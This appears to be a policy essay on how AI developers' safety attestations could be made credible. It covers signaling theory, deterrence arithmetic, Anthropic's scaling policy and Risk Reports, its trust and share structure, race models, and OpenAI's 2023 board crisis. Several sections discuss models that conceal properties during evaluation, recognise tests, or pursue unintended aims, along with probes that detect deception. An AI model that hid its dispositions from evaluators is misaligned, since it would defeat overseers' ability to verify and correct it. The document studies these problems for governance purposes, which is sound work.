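# Internal Mechanisms That Could Make AI Developers' Attestations Credible

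## Why a developer's word is weak evidence and what could strengthen it

An attestation is a responsible party's formal statement that something meets a stated standard. Company executives attest to their accounts, and aircraft makers attest that a design meets the safety rules. An AI developer can attest to its own system in the same way. The most consequential attestation would be that a system is fit to hold authority, meaning safe and reliable enough to have power to decide or act in matters where people cannot readily correct it. A system would need to meet that standard if it balanced a power grid faster than its operators could follow, or if it supervised other AI systems whose work no person read.

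The closest existing equivalents to such attestations are developers' published claims that their models pose little risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early example from the company that makes the Claude models, judged the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes such assessments periodically as Risk Reports. According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment (roughly, models pursuing aims that nobody intended) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

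A claim that a model poses little risk is weaker than a claim that it is fit for a position of authority, since a model may pose little risk only because it is too limited to do much damage. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that the case for a model's safety may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As models grow more capable, developers can no longer rely on those limits and have to argue from what the model is disposed to do, which is much harder to establish.

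### Dishonesty and ignorance

An attestation can be false because the developer is dishonest or because it is sincerely mistaken. A dishonest developer knows or suspects that the system is unfit and attests anyway, with customers, investors and rivals in mind. The two failures need different remedies. Penalties, vetoes and whistleblower protections address dishonesty, but they do little for a company whose tests cannot distinguish a fit system from an unfit one. A penalty that falls only on people who knowingly attest to something false can even add to the ignorance, because it gives the developer a reason not to run a test whose result it would have to disclose.

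An AI developer may well not know whether its own safety claims are true. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

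Examining a model's internal activity can help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. In realistic concealment scenarios, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results are encouraging, but researchers devised the scenarios, and the probes may miss kinds of deception that nobody anticipated. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which the developer has but independent verifiers working under current regulations do not. The developer is therefore best placed to know whether a system is fit, but also has the most to gain from saying that it is.

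A company can misjudge risks in good faith, and Anthropic is fairly open about how much it does not know. In its scaling policy, it declines to give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low, partly because the analysis was not rigorous enough. METR viewed the August report more favourably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning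 threshold.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that has the same direct consequences for its speaker whether it is true or false. Economists think it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Suppose Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one if she is able, and 0 and 1 respectively if she is less able. In both cases she wants the job the employer wants her to have, so the employer can believe what she says about her ability.

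If the demanding job pays better, so that the less able Sally also gets 2 from it, both types will claim high ability and the claim will carry no information. An employer who initially thinks the two types equally likely does best to ignore the claim and assign the easy job, which has an expected payoff of 1.5 in Farrell and Rabin's example, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job. The able Sally then gets 0 even though she told the truth. In *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result that no equilibrium is informative if the speaker always wants the listener to take the same action.

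A developer seeking authority for its system is close to this second Sally. It wants others to believe the system is fit whether or not that's true. When no developer can be believed, those whose systems really are fit lose out, so they have a selfish reason to look for something better than their word.

The match is not exact, because a developer would also suffer if its system caused a disaster. Farrell and Rabin's third case covers such mixed motives. In it, Sally wants the employer to overestimate her ability, but only by a limited amount. Vague statements can still be informative in this case, because any exaggeration available to her would overstate her ability by more than she wants. The further her interests diverge from the employer's, the vaguer the statements have to be. A scale of "low" and "very low" might convey some information in this way. Farrell and Rabin also suggest that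 listeners ask why the speaker would want them to believe a claim. Anthropic's admission that its risk rating had gone up is easier to believe than a claim that it had gone down.

A costly signal is an act that would cost a dishonest speaker much more than an honest one. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which gives the example of two groups of workers, one with a productivity of 1 and the other of 2. An employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education, y, each worker has. Education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

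The less productive workers forgo the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so y\* must be above 1. The more productive workers acquire it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. At y\* = 1.5, a less productive worker would net 0.5 with the education, less than the wage of 1 without it, while a more productive worker would net 1.25. The workers' choices therefore confirm the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive. If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would acquire it and the employer would learn nothing. To be informative, a signal must cost more for the type the listener wants to screen out.

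Political scientists applied the idea to diplomacy, where a government wants others to believe its threats and promises. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. A leader can tie hands by ensuring that backing down would hurt them later, for example by making a public pledge that voters would be angry to see broken. A leader can also sink costs by spending heavily at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands. Fearon adds that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

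Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the signaler incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on later conduct. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of signal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from CSET |
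|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it falls only on a broken promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Sustained verification; tools that account for chip use in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes: keeping the promise offsets it | Investments in more interpretable models |

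Quek also ran experiments on whether each kind of costly signal makes a claim more credible to people. All four kinds did when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. The experiments measured whether the signals persuaded people, not whether people were right to be persuaded.

The four kinds are not equally useful for a developer's attestation. Sunk costs work between states because a government that is ready to fight will pay for a mobilisation that a less determined one would not. But a company with an unfit system may want authority for it just as badly as a company with a fit one. If a company spends a billion dollars on a testing centre, outsiders learn that it is rich and ambitious, but very little about what the tests found. Installment costs have the same weakness unless the continuing checks are harder for an unfit system to pass than for a fit one.

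Tied hands and reducible costs come closer to meeting Spence's requirement because both can make a false attestation cost more than a true one. A developer ties its hands when it promises to pay compensation if its claim proves false. It takes on a reducible cost when it deposits the money in advance and gets it back if the claim holds up. Either arrangement works only if someone discovers when a claim is false.

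### When honesty pays

An inequality makes that last proviso exact. Let G be what the developer gains if others falsely believe that its unfit system is fit, p the chance that someone exposes the falsehood, and L what the developer loses on exposure. A developer that cares only about its expected profit has reason to be honest when

p × L > G.

This is a simple case of the account of lawbreaking in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), where a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere.

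Suppose a false attestation would gain a developer $10 billion, with a 20% chance of exposure and a loss of $20 billion if exposed. These figures are invented but not absurd for a large developer. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20, or $4 billion, so the false attestation is worth $6 billion on average. The condition fails even though the loss is twice the gain. To meet it by changing only one figure, the loss would have to exceed $50 billion or the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50%. Raising both requires smaller increases, since at a 40% chance any loss above $25 billion is enough. If exposure also cancels the original gain, for instance because customers end their contracts, that forfeited gain counts as part of L.

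Becker shows that when offenders are indifferent to risk, a huge penalty can make up for a tiny chance of detection, so society can save on enforcement by catching very few offenders and punishing them severely. This approach has limits for AI developers, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the executive who signs for it has even less to lose. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, that pattern implies that offenders like risk, and a company betting everything on being first may like it too. Raising the chance of exposure deters such a developer more than a proportional increase in the fine.

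Race pressure, the incentive to weaken or skip a check because competitors may get ahead, raises G by making it more valuable to be believed now. A stake that was large enough when the company posted it can therefore become too small. If race pressure triples G to $30 billion while the chance of exposure stays at 20%, the loss needed to keep the developer honest rises from $50 billion to $150 billion.

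*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme form of this problem, in which the United States tries to assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two difficulties. Powerful AI might make the gain from breaking the promise so large that any penalty pledged today would look trivial. Intentions can also change, because leaders are replaced and because power may change those who hold it. Both difficulties apply to companies on a smaller scale. A developer's revenue can grow until the penalty it pledged is too small to deter it, and the board members who made the promise may be replaced before it has to be kept.

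A developer may still tell the truth when the inequality fails. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory predicts, and some developers would presumably tell the truth even at great loss to themselves. But outsiders would then be relying on the developer's character, which they cannot easily inspect.

### How far an attestation should move belief

The inequality deals with the developer's incentives. How much an outsider should believe is a question for Bayes' rule, which compares how often developers attest fit systems with how often they attest unfit ones. Suppose that before hearing anything the outsider puts the chance that a system is fit at 70%, and that developers attest 95% of fit systems. Write u for the share of unfit systems that they also attest. The chance that an attested system is fit is then

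(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × u).

If 700 of 1,000 systems are fit and 300 are unfit, a system has a 70% chance of being fit before anyone attests it. Developers attest 665 of the fit systems. If they also attest 80% of the unfit ones, that adds 240, and 665 of the 905 attested systems are fit, or about 73%, which is only roughly three percentage points higher. If they attest only 20% of the unfit ones, that adds 60, and 665 of 725 are fit, or about 92%. An attestation is more valuable the less often unfit systems receive one. A missing attestation also becomes more informative, since a system without one has about a 13% chance of being fit where developers attest 20% of unfit systems, compared with 37% where they attest 80%.

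If the developer is completely honest but its tests miss half of all unfit systems, it will sincerely attest 150 of the 300 unfit systems. Of the 815 systems it attests in total, 665 are fit, or about 82%. Honesty alone cannot raise confidence in its attestations above that level. Even if it attested every fit system, the figure would still round to 82%.

The same arithmetic separates the damage done by dishonesty from the damage done by ignorance. Of the 300 unfit systems, tests might miss 150 and catch 150, and developers might attest all those missed and 90 of those caught, for a total of 240. Making every developer honest would eliminate the 90 and raise belief that an attested system is fit from 73% to 82%. Raising it further to 92% would also require tests that miss only one unfit system in five. Even then, one attested system in twelve would be unfit, which is a poor record for anything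 that people cannot readily correct. To reach 99%, developers could attest only about 7 of the 300 unfit systems.

### Five questions to ask of any device

The devices a developer might adopt range from a safety officer's veto to money held by a third party. Most give power or information to a person or body, called the holder. Five questions help to judge whether a device makes the developer's attestation more believable.

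1. Can the holder stop or contradict the company? An officer with sign-off authority, the power to stop a release by withholding approval, can stop it. A whistleblower or an outside reviewer can usually only contradict it, and an adviser whose advice stays confidential can do neither.

2. Who can remove the holder? A veto is worth little if the executive whose release it blocks can dismiss the person who casts it, or can decide not to renew a reviewer's contract.

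3. How likely is it that someone exposes a false claim? This is p in the inequality. It depends on how good the tests are, on who sees the results, and on whether those people are free to talk.

4. What does the company, or the person who signed, then lose? This is L, and it may consist of money, reputation, a career or liberty. A loss that falls on shareholders may not trouble the executive who made the claim.

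5. How cheaply can the company withdraw the device? A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes it hard or expensive to go back on one's word later. If a company can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon, at no cost, the policy will bind it only for as long as it wants to be bound.

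## A safety officer and a pause pledge: Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In that first version, Anthropic created a safety officer to oversee the policy and pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Both measures could make the company's safety claims easier to believe. Anthropic has kept the officer role but withdrew the pledge in February 2026.

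### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Under the policy, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether safety work gets enough resources, receives staff reports of noncompliance, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it.

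The policy gives the officer wide powers but little protection. It contains no fixed term, no safeguard against dismissal and no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders with senior executive jobs. Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder would have more standing to refuse a release than an ordinary employee and would be harder for a chief executive to push aside, which partly makes up for the missing protections. But a co-founder also owns a large stake in the company, so he would share in any gains from a false attestation and have more reason to approve a doubtful release.

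### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Four steps lead to an ordinary one:

1. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead.
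4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial interest in the company that elects most of the board.

The board and the trust therefore learn of an ordinary decision after the two executives have made it. The report comes with the internal criticism, so a director can still see what staff objected to. At least 200 employees also receive the report unredacted, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a false claim. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. They now get one with minimal redactions, a change Anthropic attributed to the sensitivity of some material and to the company's growth.

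The procedure changes when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an argument defends a release as acceptable because competitors' systems already impose similar risk. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help someone build a weapon. Withdrawing any one model would barely reduce the danger because the other four would still be available. Each company can therefore defend its own model, even though all five together make the world much less safe. Companies are more tempted to use this argument when they are racing, and they can apply it more easily when their rivals are careless.

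In such a case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

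This is the strongest check in the procedure, but it applies only if someone decides that the marginal risk argument plays a "major role", and the officer interprets the policy. The executives whose decision the extra votes would check can therefore influence whether the votes take place. They could avoid the votes by concluding that the absolute risk is low, since they would then not need the argument.

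Shortly before Anthropic's share offering, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust was entitled to fill four of them, one of which was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. If the six sitting directors had split evenly over a Risk Report, the chief executive could have decided in favour of a report he had already approved. Only the trust's separate vote could have prevented this.

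### The pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In Fearon's terms, the company had tied its hands, since the pledge would be little burden until it reached a dangerous level unprepared, when it would have to pause or damage its reputation by breaking the pledge.

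Williams and Freund trace the history of an escape clause in a footnote to the pledge. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI might help to stop it. The policy's second version, of October 2024, broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger.

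Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception to its pledge only in something close to a global emergency. The 2024 policy allowed one if a competitor was careless, so from then on the pledge depended on what Anthropic's rivals did. Many readers still took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to promote the recommendations but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

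Anthropic also made many smaller changes, and not all of them loosened the policy. In October 2024 it reported that during the first year it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to withstand. But in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

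The policy can change only if the chief executive and the officer propose the change and the board approves it. The board must consult the trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years. It publishes each one with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when a commitment is removed, but they cannot prevent it.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge

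The company gave two reasons. The first is a collective action problem, in which each party is better off if all show restraint but worse off if it does so alone. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

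The argument assumes that rivals would behave much the same whether or not Anthropic paused. If a pause by a leading company would ease the pressure on the others, or alarm governments into acting, it could make the world safer even though the company fell behind. The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its rivals. Any developer can believe this of itself, and one that believes it wrongly will reach the same conclusion.

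The second reason is that a company has a motive to conclude that it has not crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers a pause or very costly safeguards. Events in February 2026 fit this account. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to write a formal case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own aims. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a sabotage risk report anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold.

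Its replacement depends mainly on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate there would have been without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible main cause. For example, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement, because it would contain two normal years of progress.

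Whether Anthropic has crossed this line has been a very close call. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version of the August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nonetheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line by 15 July. On 8 July, Anthropic had clarified the definition to exclude cases where AI merely kept overall progress from slowing down.

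Anthropic then declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The declaration may support the company's second reason, because meeting the threshold no longer obliges it to pause and so is easier to admit. But the company made the declaration in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, which may have prompted the admission more than the gentler policy did.

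### The critics' case

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about version 3.0. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. They expect a much weaker reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway.

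They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their commitments without adding the new reports. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. And they argue that if Anthropic sees the problem as one of collective action, it should have pushed harder for regulation.

Their view became more positive on reflection. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and valued the Risk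 Reports, which also cover models used only internally.

Their verdict is reasonable if the pledge was already close to worthless. But the pledge could help make attestations credible even if Anthropic was not certain to pause. Even a modest chance that breaking the pledge would damage the company gave it another reason not to release an unsafe model. The withdrawal removed that reason when the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its thresholds.

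Williams and Freund acknowledge that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of the change. In November 2026, as the company prepared to list its shares, it was also criticized for the speed of its research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by Max Tegmark, published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race to recursive self-improvement", meaning the pursuit of AI that can build better versions of itself. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported the criticism in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

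Anthropic lost some trust by withdrawing the pledge, but not enough to keep it from listing its shares nine months later. The institute's main complaint was about the race to self-improving AI, so it is weak evidence of how much the withdrawal itself damaged trust.

### Lone and conditional pledges

A simple game between two developers, A and B, shows why a lone pledge is hard to keep. Each can pause or proceed. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

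| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather pause together, which gives each of them 3, than race, which gives each of them 1. But A does better by proceeding whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. The same is true of B, so both proceed.

Suppose that A alone pledges to pause. B still prefers to proceed, because if A pauses, B gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. A then gets 0 if it keeps its pledge and 1 if it breaks it. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking the pledge would give A reason to keep it, but A would then get its worst outcome while B built its system anyway.

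If A instead pledges to pause only if B does, B's choice changes.

| A's pledge | B's payoff if it pauses | B's payoff if it proceeds | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so A proceeds | 0 | 1 | Proceed |
| To pause whatever B does | 3 | 4 | Proceed |
| To pause only if B pauses | 3 | 1 | Pause |

The conditional pledge works only if A still faces a penalty of more than 1 for breaking its word and can see what B is doing. The penalty must exceed 1 because once B has paused, A could get 4 instead of 3 by breaking the pledge. To see how well A must be able to monitor B, suppose B pretends to pause, and A discovers this with probability q and resumes work soon enough to bring B's payoff down to 1. Pretending then gives B an average payoff of 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it gets by honestly pausing only if q is above one third.

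More rivals make this harder. If A has four rivals and an independent 80% chance of confirming that each one has paused, it has only a 41% chance of confirming all four.

The table also depends on what the developers expect from a race. If A believed that its own release would greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin A too, its payoff from proceeding alongside B could fall below 0, and it would then pause alone even without a pledge. Anyone who uses this kind of table to defend proceeding must therefore believe either that the race is survivable or that a lone pause would do little to make it safer.

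Anthropic's chief executive gives another reason why restraint might benefit a developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, this recruiting benefit would raise A's payoff from pausing alone, and A would willingly keep a lone pledge if that payoff rose above 1. This seems plausible for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a report, but much less plausible for a pause that delays progress by months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that while Anthropic sets this example, it is also racing to build superintelligence, which spurs its rivals to race as well.

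### What Anthropic still promises

The pledge that remains is conditional. Anthropic lists three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
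| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles the conditional pledge in the game, except that it depends on rivals' safeguards rather than on whether they pause. It does not bind Anthropic if even one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic lacks evidence that a careful competitor is careful. The first promise applies only to a clear leader, and Amodei has written that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic would also decide for itself whether either scenario had arisen, and it admits that it will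 often lack the information to know.

The company has nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. In late November 2026, Amodei disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reports training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

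If the leading companies are three months apart, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that gap, so this was a real sacrifice. It is also evidence against the simplest reading of the game, in which no developer ever holds back alone. But the delay is in the past, and it does not increase what the company would lose by breaking a future promise. Outsiders also have only the company's word for when training would otherwise have started. In the same essay, Amodei called a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation to slow the whole industry. That proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation.

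### A model of the race

Developers can also compete by giving up a little safety at a time. In the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

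A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let it win and expect s(1 − e). Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, overtake the leader and expect almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

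s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore will not choose a safety level above Δ/e, unless its lead is large enough to be fully safe and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40%, while halving the lead instead raises it to 85%.

The paper's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity can also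 increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

This result complicates the case for Risk Reports, because a report that reveals how capable a model is may speed up rivals. Zinner notes that Anthropic also said its redactions in METR's work were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But the result concerns information about capability, so it does not count against publishing evidence about safeguards.

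It makes strong assumptions: there is a single race, the winner takes everything, safety always slows a team down, only the winner's safety matters, and the teams cannot make binding promises to each other. Actual developers release new models every few months, and an unsafe product can lose them customers. The winner-takes-all assumption would become more realistic if AI began to automate AI research so quickly that the first company to reach that point pulled away from the rest. Anthropic wrote its research threshold to detect the start of that process, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve such automation.

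### The Long-Term Benefit Trust after the share offering

A body that does not profit from winning the race could in principle resist these pressures better than an executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust as an independent body whose five members would have no financial interest in the company and would gradually gain the power to select a majority of its board.

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focuses on this provision. Outsiders could not determine whether the trust was powerless because, as loops notes, the trust agreement is not public.

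Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Generally elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
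| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

This structure protects the trust from outside investors. Even if every public shareholder wanted faster releases, the founders could outvote them on general matters, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. The trust can therefore replace directors, who appoint the chief executive.

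The trust is much less independent of the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders include the chief executive and the first two Responsible Scaling Officers, who are among the people the trust is supposed to oversee. The founders' special vote ends only when fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust has the right expertise, and sees it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

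Suppose the trust refused to approve a Risk Report that relied on a marginal risk argument. The executives could ask the board to remove the trust's veto from the scaling policy, since the board only has to consult the trust about changes. The trust could respond by replacing the directors it had elected. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would then need the employees' support to overrule the trust. Many employees would know what the report had left out, but many would also own shares whose value depended on the release.

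## A board that can stop a release: OpenAI since 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, fought publicly with the company's staff, and took him back within five days. OpenAI has since given a board committee the power to halt a release, but the chief executive still makes the ordinary decisions.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money and left the nonprofit's board in control. By 2023 Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on that board.

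On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair, and he resigned the same day. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET. Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, the report that sorted AI developers' costly signals into four kinds. According to the New York Times, Altman had complained to her weeks before his dismissal that the report criticised OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's.

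The staff put the most pressure on the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Many employees had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Investors also lobbied for his return. Microsoft made the staff's threat believable by offering Altman and Brockman a new research group and, according to the employees, assuring all the staff of jobs.

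Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

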